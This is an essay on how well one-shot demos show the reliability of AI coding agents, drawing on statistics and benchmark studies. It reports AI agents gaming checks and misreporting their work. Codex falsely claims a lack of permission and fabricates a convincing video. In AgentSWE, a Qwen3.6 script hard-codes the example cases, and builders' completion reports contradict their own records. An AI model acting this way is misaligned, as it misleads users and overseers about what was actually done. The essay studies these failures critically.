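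With more attempts, the gap can widen between the share of tasks a model solves at least once and the share it solves every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) tested models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes. Kimi K3 solved 93.89% of them at least once and 17.60% all 20 times. Claude Opus 5 solved 47.53% all 20 times, 30 points more than Kimi K3, though it was only nine points ahead on a single attempt (66.50% against 57.37%). These tasks did not involve writing software, but they show how comparing models by their best runs can hide differences in reliability, which matter most to a buyer.

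Pass@k is still the right measure for someone who can make several attempts and recognise a good one. But as Hamdi and colleagues note, it does not measure whether the model can identify which of its attempts is correct. For a small game, the user can find a correct version by playing each one. For a task board with many customers, finding out which of ten versions has sound access control may take longer than generating them.

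### How many successes are enough

Suppose we know that the model in a demo was tried only once and succeeded. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of *k* successes in a row is *p*^k. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would have made the result less than 5% likely, so *k* successes rule out every rate below 0.05^(1/*k*). A single success rules out every rate below 5%.

| Successes in a row, no failures | Success rates excluded (one-sided, 95% confidence) |
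|---|---|
| 1 | below 5% |
| 3 | below 37% |
| 10 | below 74% |
| 29 | below 90% |
| 59 | below 95% |
| 299 | below 99% |
| 2,995 | below 99.9% |

The 5% in the first row is a lower limit, not a best guess. Someone who began by treating every success rate as equally likely would estimate a rate of about two in three after seeing one success. But the demo is also compatible with a model that works one time in fifteen or one that never fails. Textbook error bars don't help, because they shrink to zero width when every try succeeds, as *Position* (2025), a critique of the statistics in AI evaluations, points out.

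*DUCTILE* (2026), a study of an agent that prepares calculations for jet engine parts, uses this formula and compares its levels with those aerospace engineers require for materials. It recommends three repetitions during development and at least ten before deployment. The agent passed ten out of ten, which excludes success rates below 74%. That result alone would not be enough to certify a turbine part, and an engineer remains responsible for checking the agent's results.

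These limits assume that the tries are independent and representative. Running the task board request 59 times only shows how reliably the model builds that task board. To support a 95% rate for web applications in general, someone would need 59 different requests that fairly represent such work. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) formalize this distinction in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Repeating a task reduces the uncertainty from luck between runs but not the uncertainty about untried tasks, and no number of repeats can correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks. Ruby on Rails (2026), whose site hosts the web application tests by Kryukov and Petrov, told readers to treat three attempts at each of 21 tasks as 21 observations, not 63.

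A success can also be lucky in the sense that the agent reached the right code through a weak process. *AgentLens* (2026) examined how agents arrived at correct repairs and classed 10.7% of the successful runs as lucky in this sense, with the share ranging from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model. The repaired code is just as good either way, but a lucky repair is weaker evidence that the agent will succeed again.

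### A hundred requirements

A high success rate on each part of a product can still give a low success rate for the whole. Suppose a product has 100 requirements and the agent meets each one with probability 0.99. If the requirements are independent, the chance of meeting all of them is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37%. To meet all 100 in 95% of builds, the agent could fail each requirement only about once in 2,000 builds.

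Independence is a strong assumption. If one underlying mistake causes all the failures, they happen together, and 99% of builds are perfect. If failures never coincide, each of the 100 requirements fails in a different 1% of builds, so no build is perfect. A 99% success rate per requirement is therefore compatible with a success rate anywhere from 0 to 99% for the whole product.

Real failures probably cluster, because an agent that misunderstands the design will get many things wrong at once. Suppose that 90% of builds meet each requirement with probability 0.999, while the other 10% meet each with probability 0.909. The average is still 0.99, but about 81% of builds now meet every requirement.

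Self-correction changes the result even more. If the agent tests its work and repairs nine out of ten faults without causing new ones, the failure rate per requirement drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of a perfect build rises from 37% to 90%. This is the main reason multiplying the error rates of single steps can make agents look worse than they are. But the agent can repair only the faults it finds. Hamdi and colleagues studied 249 runs in which agents submitted wrong code after checking it. In 73.1% of them the tests covered too little, and in 28.5% the tests contained the same error as the code, so they could not have exposed it. In an experiment the researchers call exploratory, giving the testing to a separate agent raised pass^3 from 77.1% to 88.8%.

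*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which an attempt passes only if it meets every one of a task's decisive criteria. Experienced engineers wrote its 60 tasks, mostly in private production code, with requests as vague as "Make this faster." The tasks have 374 decisive criteria in total, about six each, and more than half concern something other than whether the code works, such as an honest report of what the agent checked. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of attempts, and 13 of the 19 models passed at most 18.9%. A model that met each of six independent criteria 90% of the time would meet all six 53% of the time. The tasks are harder than average because the engineers built each one around a point where a leading model had failed.

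A human team that got each of 100 requirements right 99% of the time would also usually miss at least one, which is why teams test their products and why they release them with known defects. A task board can be a finished product without a keyboard shortcut, so the count should include only requirements whose failure would leave the product unfinished.

### Does every nine cost the same?

In Karpathy's "march of nines", a demo that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine of reliability, 99% is the second, and 99.9% is the third. He told Patel that "every single nine is the same amount of work". If he is right, someone whose demo works 90% of the time has done a quarter of the work needed for a product that must work 99.99% of the time.

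If each step takes equal work, each failure removed takes ten times as much work as in the step before. In 1,000 uses, raising the success rate from 90% to 99% removes 90 failures, raising it to 99.9% removes nine more, and raising it to 99.99% removes about one more. This increase in work is plausible where developers fix the common problems first and the remaining ones are rare and unrelated, as on public roads.

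But Karpathy offered no measurements of the work, and he was unsure of the count, saying that his five years at Tesla had covered "maybe three nines or two nines". Each nine is also unlikely to take the same amount of work in every kind of software. When a single cause produces most of the remaining failures, fixing it can add several nines at once. Progress can also come from outside the project. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 20 points higher on *sudo L7* than Fable 5.1, and a team that switched models did little of the work behind that improvement. Dolgov's account of Waymo, in which later breakthroughs in AI were critical, also fits uneven steps better than equal ones.

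Proving reliability is separate from achieving it, and each further nine takes about ten times as many trials to prove. The table above requires 29 successes in a row for 90%, 299 for 99% and 2,995 for 99.9%. Automated tests can run trials quickly for a program that finishes in milliseconds, but trials take far more time and labor when each is a whole new build that an expert has to inspect. The march of nines is best read as a warning that much work follows a demo, not as a way to calculate how much.

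### Building well and running well

"It works 99% of the time" can mean that 99 in 100 builds turn out well, or that one finished program handles 99 in 100 uses. People who discuss coding agents often confuse these two rates, although one can be high while the other is low.

Suppose that agent X gets the task board right in only 60% of builds, but that good tests identify those builds. The team ships one of them, and it handles 99.99% of sessions correctly. Agent Y produces a board that looks right every time, but every board loses a card in 1% of sessions. With 1,000 sessions a day, X's board fails about once in ten days and Y's fails ten times a day. Repeated demos would favour agent Y. (These numbers, too, are invented.)

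People can easily fall into this confusion when they compare coding agents to self-driving cars. In the interview, Patel said that human drivers make a mistake about every seven years, and imagined having to release a coding agent that could make none for at least as long. A car's software drives every trip, and nobody can discard a bad trip after a crash. But a test or a reviewer can catch a coding agent's mistakes before release, and after that most programs run without the agent. The comparison fits better when a product calls a model each time someone uses it, or when an agent changes live software without review.

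A one-shot demo is weak evidence of how reliably a model builds working software, and of how reliably that software works in use. It shows one build and perhaps twenty clicks on the happy path. Pass^k measures how consistently the agent succeeds across repeated attempts, but even a perfect score cannot establish that the software is reliable in use unless the check on each build includes enough realistic use.

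### When one demo is strong evidence

A single success can still be strong evidence in principle. Suppose that a capable builder completes some task half the time and an incapable one completes it 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 50, so one success on the first try raises the estimated probability that the builder is capable from 20% to about 93%. The evidence is strong as long as incapable builders almost never complete the task, even if capable builders often fail it.

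The viewer also needs to know the number of tries. If the same builder gets ten tries and the viewer learns only that at least one succeeded, the estimate is about 72%. If the viewer learns that exactly one of the ten succeeded, the estimate drops to about 3%, because a capable builder would normally have succeeded several times. The same recording could come from either of these cases or from a single try.

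The check also has to be strict, or incapable builders will pass it more often than people expect. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* requires a change to pass all six of its checks, which cover whether the code works and whether it suits the project. In late November 2026, the best listed model, Claude Opus 5.5, did this on 39.3% of tasks. On 32 of the 50 public tasks, no leading agent succeeded. If a new model solved one of those on its first try, that would be much better evidence than any number of attractive task boards.

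Most of the benchmark's published solve rates are multiples of one ninth, which suggests about nine attempts per task, and nine failures in a row rule out only success rates above 28%. The tasks come from real changes to public projects, so a new model may have seen the solution in training. A viewer would need to know that it hadn't before treating the success as a sign of ability.

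## Familiar requests, loose requirements and attractive screens

The spaceship game calculation used an invented 60% chance that a model that can't build products would still make the game. Because that chance was so high, the model's success was only weak evidence that it can build products. The real chance will be high when the request is familiar, when it leaves most decisions open, or when people judge the result by how it looks. Popular demos often meet all three conditions.

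### What the word "Minecraft" supplies

Scott Hanselman, a programmer at Microsoft, argues in *The danger of glamourizing one shots* (2026) that people should not judge AI coding by one-shot results. He asks anyone impressed by a one-shot Minecraft to consider "how much semantic heavy lifting the word 'Minecraft' is doing", and proposes a test: request the game again without using its name.

A model can settle hundreds of decisions from the name. It can work out that the world consists of cubes, the player sees it through the character's eyes, blocks break when hit and can be placed elsewhere, and a grass block is green on top and brown at the sides. Programmers have also published many imitations, so a model has probably seen solutions to the hard parts, such as drawing thousands of cubes quickly enough.

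Even an obscure function name can be enough for a model to recall what the function should do. In one example from *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), a model received only the first line of a function named "Tickets" that took a list of the people in a queue. It reproduced a rule from its training data, in which tickets cost $25, customers pay with $25, $50 or $100 bills, and the function checks whether the seller can always give change. In another example, a model reproduced a rule for recognising credit card brands, but its code shared almost no text with the original. This kind of recall is hard to spot by searching for copied code.

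Cai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Game*, had three models write 15 small games, once from a short description and once from a full specification, and scored both versions against the full specification. The short description gave the game's name or type, the basic actions, the objective and how the game ends. These are the averages for five of the games, out of 100:

| Game | From the short description | From the full specification |
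|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 67.1 | 70.6 |
| Snake | 59.8 | 70.0 |
| Asteroids | 50.9 | 72.5 |
| Shop management | 41.5 | 65.7 |
| Farming | 35.3 | 66.2 |

Space Invaders gained almost nothing from the longer text, while the shop and farming games, which have no single famous original, gained a lot, as Hanselman's argument predicts. But Asteroids is also famous and gained nearly 22 points, and each number in the table is an average of only three programs.

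### Hiding the name and changing the rules

Taking the name out of a request removes information about what to build as well as a cue to the model's memory. A human contractor asked for "a game with blocks" would not produce Minecraft either. A fair version of Hanselman's test has to replace the name with a description and check whether the model does worse.

Becker, de Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Boardwalk*, came close to this with board games. They gave three models the written rules of 12 games, six famous and six obscure, under false names. Tic-tac-toe, for example, became "Peridot", with A and V as its pieces. Of the 108 programs the models wrote, 42 had no errors, and the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 20 of its 36 right. So even models from early 2025 could often build a game without being told its name. The famous games accounted for about 56% of the flawless programs,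 compared with the 50% expected if fame made no difference. This comparison is rough, because the researchers did not match the games for difficulty (no model wrote a flawless program for Nine Men's Morris, one of the famous games). They also did not test the games under their real names, so we can't tell how much the names would have helped.

Cai and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment on altered tasks. For each of their 15 games, they wrote nine variants, each with one main change to a rule or another part of the design, and six models built all of them. A model that was reproducing a memorised game should do worse when a rule changes. Across the 90 combinations of model and game, the variants scored lower than the standard version in 47 and higher in 43, with a median drop of 2.27 points out of 100. This is evidence against the strongest form of the familiarity argument, that models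 can only reproduce what they have seen. The evidence is limited because the standard version was also a full specification, not just a famous name, and a game with one changed rule is still recognisable.

Other experiments found larger drops. *ALIAS* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks in TLA+, a language for describing precisely how a system should behave. Replacing the familiar names in the task descriptions reduced the share of correct answers from 28.3% to 18.2%. Most of the drop came from 78 tasks in which the grading program required a particular name that the description never gave. A model could sometimes guess that name from the original wording, but not after it was replaced with a random one. On the 33 tasks that stated every name, the drop was 7.3 points, with a margin of error that included zero. *ALIAS* concludes that renaming can lower scores even when a model has memorised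 nothing.

*When Names Disappear* (2025) reports double-digit drops for nearly all the models it tested, but those models are now old, and their task was to predict a program's output. However, after the researchers changed a program's inputs, models sometimes still gave the output for the original inputs, which is a clear sign of memorisation.

These results support the first half of Hanselman's argument better than the second. A famous title supplies much of the specification, but models can also build games from written rules, including altered ones. A model that made a Minecraft clone may therefore be able to make other things too.

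Recall is also a large part of professional programming. Most login pages, shopping baskets and data tables resemble earlier ones, and an employer would want a programmer to store passwords in an established way rather than invent a new one. Hanselman complains that a one-shot Space Invaders will be the "most mid version" of the game, close to the average of everything the model has seen. A customer may want an average login page, but familiarity is more of a problem when a product's value lies in what makes it different.

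### Pelicans and invaders

The person who posts a demo usually chooses the request. *LLMs Are the Ultimate Demoware* is a blog post by a programmer who has built "demoware", software that looks good in a demonstration and disappoints in daily use. The post describes building a basic prototype and then finding a scenario in which the prototype performs well. Its description of choosing a scenario also applies to one-shot demos, although its claim that models had stopped improving rapidly was wrong.

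Some people avoid this by giving every new model the same request. Popular choices include a ball bouncing inside a spinning shape and a version of Space Invaders. In December 2025, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, asked Mistral's coding agent for a Space Invaders game. His one-sentence request specified the file format and the graphics library but no rules. The agent supplied moving enemies, shooting, a score, rising difficulty and a game-over screen, and Willison wrote that it "did OK."

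In Willison's better-known test, a model draws a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, a format in which code describes the picture. Keeping the request fixed stops the tester from choosing one that flatters a model, but it also lets AI companies train for it. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), Willison answered that he would catch them. If a model drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would try other animals on other vehicles, and a drop in quality would reveal the training.

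Castillo (2026) carried out that check in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*. Seven models drew every combination of eight animals and six vehicles three times, for a total of 1,008 pictures, and another model rated them. Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd of the 48 combinations.

A pelican on a bicycle may be hard to draw, so Castillo also estimated how difficult each combination was across all the models, then checked whether any company's model did unexpectedly well on the pelican and bicycle. No model's advantage was larger than chance could explain. The largest, for GLM-5.2, was 0.35 points on a five-point scale. The estimates were uncertain by about 0.6 points on average, so a small amount of special training could have gone unnoticed.

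The experiment also couldn't detect whether a company trains its models to draw SVG pictures in general, because that would improve every combination. Castillo says Google DeepMind does this openly. Such training isn't cheating, because it makes a model better at drawing, but it makes the pelican a poorer guide to abilities the company didn't train. People also compare models using small, attractive web apps, so companies have a similar incentive to train for those. Castillo tested only drawings, so his result doesn't show whether any company trains specifically for Space Invaders or bouncing balls.

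### A task board in one line and in twenty

People tend to ask for apps in very few words. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) collected 369 real requests for web applications, with a median length of 105 characters. In 63% of them, the requirements were partly or wholly unclear. *The Single-File Test* (Cabezas Palacios, 2026) compared one-shot web apps from four families of models, using requests with a median length of 20 words.

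"Make a task board" is shorter still. A model fails it if the page doesn't load, has no columns, doesn't accept cards or doesn't let anyone move them. A viewer would notice any of these four failures within half a minute. Here is how someone might specify the same app in twenty lines:

1. The board has three columns: "To do", "Doing" and "Done".
2. Each card has a title, an owner and an optional due date.
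3. Titles have between 1 and 120 characters.
4. People can move cards with a mouse or a keyboard.
5. Cards stay in the order in which people arrange them.
6. "Doing" holds at most five cards.
7. A sixth card returns to its old column, with an explanation.
8. Cards turn red when they are overdue in the owner's time zone.
9. Each person can undo their own last ten moves.
10. People can recover deleted cards for 30 days.
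11. People sign in with an email address and a password.
12. People see only the boards they belong to.
13. Guests can read cards but not change them.
14. Only a board's owner can delete it.
15. Changes reach other people's screens within two seconds.
16. If two people move the same card at once, the first move counts and the second person sees a notice.
17. Saved changes survive a restart.
18. Changes made offline reach the board when the connection returns.
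19. Search covers 10,000 cards in under a second.
20. Owners can export a board as a spreadsheet.

This version can fail in at least twenty ways, and more when the lines interact. Suppose Ana moves a card out of a full "Doing" column, Ben puts another card in the free slot, and Ana presses undo. Line 9 requires her card to come back, but line 6 forbids it. The specification doesn't define which rule takes precedence, so the developer has to notice the conflict and decide. Twenty lines make 190 pairs, and although most never conflict, someone has to find those that do.

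The same program can pass the short request and fail the long one. Suppose 16 of the long request's twenty lines settle something the short request leaves open, and a model given only the short request makes the choice the customer wanted 80% of the time on each (an invented figure), independently. About 3% of its boards will match all 16 choices (0.8^16 ≈ 0.028), though nearly all of its boards may satisfy "Make a task board".

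This effect was milder in the 15 games that Cai and colleagues tested. Games built from short descriptions averaged 50.6 points when scored against the full specifications, while games built from the full specifications averaged 68.6. The same models wrote both sets, so the difference comes from how much of the requirements the prompts included. A long specification makes a test stricter, but it also helps the model. A customer who wants a particular product will usually get closer to it by writing a longer specification.

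Models can still miss written requirements. In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added five instructions on matters such as style, documentation and error handling to short programming tasks. The best of 31 models followed all five in 47% of everyday tasks and 41% of contest problems. A fairly small failure rate on each instruction is enough to produce this result, as with the product that had 100 requirements. Current models probably do better than these 2025 models.

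Requirements can also be in a person's head. For *AI GameStore* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 recreate 100 existing games from descriptions. The model first fixed the bugs that automated tests found. A human player then tried each game and asked for changes until it was good enough, which took 4.7 rounds on average. A viewer with no particular game in mind might have accepted many of the first versions. But each round took only about two minutes, so the first versions were already close to what the player wanted.

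### What voters see

Public leaderboards rank models by people's votes on the apps the models generate. On Code Arena, which LMArena (now called Arena) launched in November 2025, a user types a request, two models each build an app, and the user votes for the better one. According to LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, voters can use the running app and read its source code, and they judge both how well it works and how it looks. They see much more than someone watching a posted recording. The announcement gives no figure for testing time, so a vote may follow ten minutes of use or a glance. By July 2026, Arena also supported apps with databases and server code, where many faults do not appear on the screen.

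Design Arena, another voting site, uses a language model to read users' follow-up requests and score how satisfied they sound and how often the model being tested recovers after a complaint. These scores cover what happens after the first version, which a vote on that version can't.

Some studies deliberately ask people to vote on appearance alone. *UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) collected 4,075 votes from designers, web developers and other professionals on sites built by ten AI tools. Voters had to view the whole page and choose the project they would be more likely to deliver to a client. The study left out loading time, accessibility and code quality, which a client would also care about.

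Liu and colleagues compared votes with functional tests. An AI agent used each app as a software tester would, for up to 100 steps, while a program recorded which parts of the code ran. Language models then scored the app's looks, its usability and how well it met the request. In 85% of 197 pairs of apps, voters preferred the app with the higher score. The scores also produced a ranking of 17 models close to Code Arena's, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

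These figures may make votes look better than they are. Looks made up a third of the overall score, so the scores and votes would have partly agreed even if voters had ignored whether the apps worked. Six reviewers had also checked and corrected the votes before the comparison, so the 85% does not measure how well quick, unchecked votes perform. Still, voters seldom made a blatant mistake. Among the 50 pairs with the clearest difference in score, they disagreed with the tests once, when someone preferred a polished app that crashed on its main function to a plainer one that worked.

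Looks are a better guide to usability when averaged over many of a model's apps than in a single app, such as a demo. When Liu and colleagues averaged each model's results over hundreds of apps, looks and usability had a correlation of 0.85, so models that made prettier apps mostly made more usable ones. Across individual apps, the correlation was only 0.36, so looks accounted for about 13% of the differences in usability. Even the averages had exceptions, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which came first for looks and sixth for usability.

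People who only watch an app may not separate how it looks from how well it works. Cabezas Palacios scored 68 one-shot apps from screen recordings on how well they followed the request, how well they worked and how good they looked. A single underlying factor explained 92.8% of the variation in these scores. If the three scores varied equally, that would mean an average correlation of about 0.9 between them. The apps that looked good may also have worked well, but Cabezas Palacios warns of a possible halo effect, in which a good impression in one respect raises the other scores. The only human scorer often knew which model had made the app. *AAAWorld* (2026), a benchmark of generated games, reduces the risk of a halo effect by having people play each game before they rate it against an existing one.

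Models also tend to do better on the parts of a game that show up in a screenshot. Cai and colleagues gave games written by 14 models an average of 81 out of 100 for having the right objects and 70 for visual presentation, but only 46 for the rules and 44 for how the game ends. The scales differ, so the exact gaps mean little. The models wrote these games with reasoning switched off and without running them. An agent that could play its own game might notice if the game never ended.

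Appearance is still a requirement. Jung and colleagues cite a Stanford study in which 46% of people's comments on the credibility of websites mentioned how the sites looked. A task board that nobody can read is useless even if its database works perfectly. For a company's landing page, an attractive screen may be most of what the customer is paying for, and a one-shot demo is then good evidence that the model can build what the customer needs. But it is weak evidence that the parts viewers can't see are equally good.

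### A convincing video of the wrong cause

A recording can mislead even an experienced programmer who asks for proof. Dan Luu describes such a case in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026). In 2025, Luu asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find which commit (a saved change to the code) had introduced a user interface bug. Codex first named a commit outside the date range Luu had given, then one or two others that were obviously wrong, then a plausible one. Luu asked Codex to prove or disprove the last answer, and Codex reported that a test had confirmed it.

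Luu then asked for a video made with the complete software in the normal browser test environment. The agent falsely replied that it lacked permission, and offered a video from a different setup. That video showed the feature working before the commit and failing after it. Luu found it convincing but suspected something was wrong and repeated the steps by hand. The commit had not caused the bug. The agent had built an artificial browser environment that produced the failure shown in the video.

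This video was about a bug rather than a demo of a new app, and one anecdote can't show how often agents do this. But it shows that a recording's reliability depends on the setup behind it, which viewers usually can't see. Willison had a milder experience in October 2025, when he used his phone to ask an agent for a web page that ran an old program for counting lines of code. The page seemed to work, so he published it. He later found that the agent had given up on running the old program and rewritten it in another language. With about an hour of his guidance, the agent then built what he had asked for.

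Luu now uses agents heavily and still considers a video necessary when a person will review a visible bug. In Luu's experience, requiring agents to produce a video reduces false reports somewhat, and having other agents separately check the video and the test code behind it reduces them further.

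## Demonstrated and delivered quality measured on the same software

Luu exposed the misleading video by repeating its steps by hand. In 2026 several research groups did this kind of checking on a larger scale. They let an agent build a program and decide when it was finished, then ran the program on held-out tests. Because the demonstration and the delivery came from the same code, the researchers could measure the gap between them directly, at least for the properties their tests covered.

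### Two visible cases and six hidden ones

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found a very large gap between demonstrated and delivered quality. It tested coding agents on 25 commissions to build or improve an agent, meaning here a program that uses a language model to do one recurring job. Ten commissions were for a new agent built from an empty folder, and ten were for new features in an existing product, such as the coding agents Aider and OpenHands. The other five were to raise a working agent's score on a public benchmark.

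One of the new agents had to translate scientific papers and produce a viewer that shows the translation beside the original. One example case is a four-page materials-science note whose third page is a faint, slightly crooked scan and whose fourth is in landscape. The translation has to follow a supplied glossary exactly.

For new agents and new features, the builder receives written requirements and two such example cases. It can submit versions as it works, and gets scores and feedback on the two examples each time. Once it stops, the researchers freeze the program and run it on six further cases, which also test written requirements that the examples don't cover. A run that crashes, exceeds its time limit or leaves no readable output scores zero. A language model grades the other runs from 0 to 100 against a rubric.

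Wang and colleagues define the "fidelity" of a delivered agent as

*F* = *V* × average of *μ*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* is a case, *y* is what the agent does with it, and *μ* is a grade from 0 to 1 for how well *y* satisfies the requirement. The average covers every case that the requirement implies, and repeated runs of each, since the model inside the agent may act differently each time. *V* is 1 if the agent meets the basic conditions, such as launching at all, and 0 otherwise. Nobody can test every case, so the researchers estimate *F* once on the example cases *D* and once on the held-out cases *H*, and subtract:

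gap = *F*(*D*) − *F*(*H*)

A customer who watches the agent handle the examples sees only *F*(*D*).

Eleven of the 50 builds from an empty folder finished development with at least 90 points out of 100 on the examples. Those eleven averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases, while the other 39 averaged about 11.6. Eleven builds are a small sample, and the commissions differed in difficulty, but a near-perfect demonstration seems to have been almost useless here as evidence of delivered quality. Builders did somewhat better on existing products, where the best two averaged 31.6.

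Part of this gap comes from the study's design, because two examples cannot cover a long specification and the held-out cases were designed to test what those examples miss. The five benchmark tasks allow a cleaner comparison, since their visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. On these tasks, the chosen versions beat the starting agent by 13.1 points on the visible cases and by 1.8 on the hidden ones. Some of that difference comes from selection, because the researchers froze whichever version had scored highest on the visible cases, much as someone might post the best of ten tries. In 19 of the 25 runs, that version solved at most one more visible case than the runner-up.

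### How the deliveries failed

One of the failed deliveries was almost purely a demo. Wang and colleagues asked the model Qwen3.6 for an agent that analyses databases, and it wrote a 2,073-line script that never called a language model. The script searched each request for phrases from the two example cases and ran queries written for those cases. Its score on the examples climbed from 38 to 99 and ended at 96. When the researchers gave the script other questions about other databases, five of the six runs stopped after a hundredth of a second with the message "Unknown case type: None", and the sixth also failed.

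Few builders were this blatant, but many fitted their work to the cases they could see. The researchers found signs of this in 14 of the 25 benchmark runs and in 13 of the 33 runs that delivered new features for an existing product.

The paper calls other deliveries hollow because their code reads as complete but does no useful work when it runs. Agents built from an empty folder failed a basic check in 58% of held-out runs, nearly always by crashing or running out of time. Wang and colleagues also had a model grade the source code without running it. Excluding Qwen3.6, which did worst on both measures, programs that scored zero in use got 44.2 for their code, and those that scored above zero got 45.8. Reading the code was therefore hardly more informative than watching the demonstration. Some programs also failed without warning. One version of a documentation tool left four of its five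 required outputs empty on every held-out case but reported that its run was complete.

The builders' own reports were a better guide, though an uneven one. In 40 final reports, the builder claimed to have finished the work, but nine of those reports contradicted the builder's own records. In several, the builder vouched for code that had never run in its final form. In another 21 reports, the builder admitted that something was missing or broken, and the records contradicted none of them. A customer can rely more on an agent's admission of failure than on its claim of success. The audit compared reports only with what the builder had seen and done, so an honest report could still describe an agent that failed the hidden cases.

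### Changing the building conditions

Wang and colleagues then varied the conditions for two of the commissions, the paper translator and an agent that turns documents into editable slides. Each figure below is the average held-out score, out of 100, of three builds by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The first three rows come from one experiment and the last three from another with more held-out cases, so scores are comparable only within each set of three rows.

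| Building conditions | Paper translator | Slide maker |
|---|---|---|
| No example cases | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Two example cases | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| Four example cases | 33.2 | 15.2 |
| No extra advice | 39.2 | 29.6 |
| A prescribed design | 40.4 | 7.4 |
| An instruction to write more cases and test the whole agent | 48.9 | 31.2 |

Builders overfit to the examples, but they did far worse without any. The examples probably clarify details of format that the documents leave unclear. Adding two more examples did not improve the results. The translator did better with the instruction to test, but the improvement is within the variation between builds. For the slide maker, the instruction barely changed the average but made the three builds more alike.

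More running time did not close the gap either. When the researchers rebuilt all ten new agents with 25 minutes per case instead of ten, and required a record of each run, the final scores averaged 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the held-out cases. The gap varied widely between agents. An agent that proves theorems scored 100 on the examples and 16.7 on the held-out cases, while one that answers questions about documents scored 98.8 and 81.2, a drop that a customer might well accept.

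Chance also affected the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol added the same features to a tutoring program three times and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. Most of the main results come from a single build for each model and task, so individual scores are weak evidence.

The averages in *AgentSWE* also apply more narrowly than they may appear to. The builders included no Claude or Gemini model, and OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also helped write the tasks, competed as a builder and graded the new agents. A score of zero can also have a trivial cause. Nearly half of the runs that failed a basic check crashed within a second, typically because the agent misread its input or tried to install software in a folder where the rules forbade it. A real customer would notice such a crash at once and ask for a fix.

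But feedback did not always lead to a fix. In eight of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ten feature commissions, the final delivery still violated a requirement that the feedback had flagged as violated.

### Web apps that start and web apps that work

The usual demo is much more like a web app than an agent that translates papers. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models build web apps from plain-language descriptions. Its 100 descriptions include a habit tracker, a site for reserving parking spaces and a company tool for approving purchases. Vals AI, the testing company behind the benchmark, made them longer than a typical vibe-coding prompt so that independent developers should be able to build an app that passes every test.

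The builder gets up to five hours, a terminal, a browser, and test versions of real payment and email services. Then a separate agent uses the finished app in a browser, as a customer would. In a social media app, for example, it might create an account, write a post, comment on it and sign out. The benchmark has 964 such workflows, with 10,131 steps in total. Under the original rules, a workflow passed if at least 90% of its steps worked, and an app's score was the share of its workflows that passed.

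In March 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of 16 models, averaging 61.8% on the 50 apps in the test set. All the apps built by the five best models started, so each could have supplied an opening screen for a demo. But 12.8% of those apps passed no workflow, and only 8.8% passed every one.

Apps were much harder to build when they relied on external services. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 71% on apps without external services and 30% on those that needed both payments and email. Only seven apps needed both, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The drop does fit Karpathy's experience with MenuGen, which took him a week of work after the demo already ran.

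Tran and colleagues also classified the failures in apps that did start. Missing features accounted for 46.7%, and problems with login or user roles for 20.4%. Only 1.9% involved wrong data or faulty server logic. The true share of these is probably higher, because an agent clicking through pages has few ways to notice faults such as a refund paid twice after a crash.

Scores rose quickly after March, and in late October copies of the leaderboard on other sites showed a best score of about 92%. On November 23, Vals AI tightened its grading rule so that a workflow passes only if every step works, and regraded the apps the models had already built. According to its *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), all scores fell, and only the grading had changed. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 83.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 80.9%.

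The true improvement since March is larger than the 22 points between 61.8% and 83.5%, because the newer figure is based on a stricter standard. The regrading also shows how much a delivered score depends on the pass mark, since the same apps scored higher when one step in ten could fail.

A well-chosen automated tester agrees with human reviewers almost as often as they agree with each other. Human reviewers who repeated the steps by hand agreed with each other on 89 to 94% of them. The original tester, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with the humans on 86%, while GPT-5.2 in the same role agreed on only 36%. The benchmark's limited coverage is a bigger weakness. All the apps use one set of web technologies, and nobody graded their security, visual design or code quality.

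### Do agents that test their work deliver more?

Among the 16 models, those that used the browser more often while building tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72). The correlation was the same after Tran and colleagues controlled for how long each model had worked. The number of edits was barely correlated with score (0.09). GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex are closely related, but GPT-5.2 used the browser about 26 times per app and scored 53.5%, while GPT-5.2-Codex used it about nine times and scored 37.9%.

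A stronger model may both test more and write better code, so the link between testing and quality does not show that agents should simply test more. A model whose app never starts also has little to look at in a browser, and three of the models could not properly see the pages they opened. The experiment with the translator and the slide maker is more direct evidence because the researchers changed only the instructions, and the gains were small or uncertain. Hamdi and colleagues' finding that agents' own tests often cover too little would explain this.

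The correlation is still useful to someone watching a demo. A model that opened its own app, tried the buttons and fixed the problems it found has done more than one that wrote the code in a single pass, even if the two recordings look alike.

### Passing 95% of the tests and passing all of them

A web app can meet its description in many ways, and a tester has to accept all of them. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) removes that freedom by requiring the builder to reproduce an existing program's behavior exactly. It uses 200 open-source programs, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. The builder receives the documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not inspect, without the source code. It can write its version in any programming language but has no internet access.

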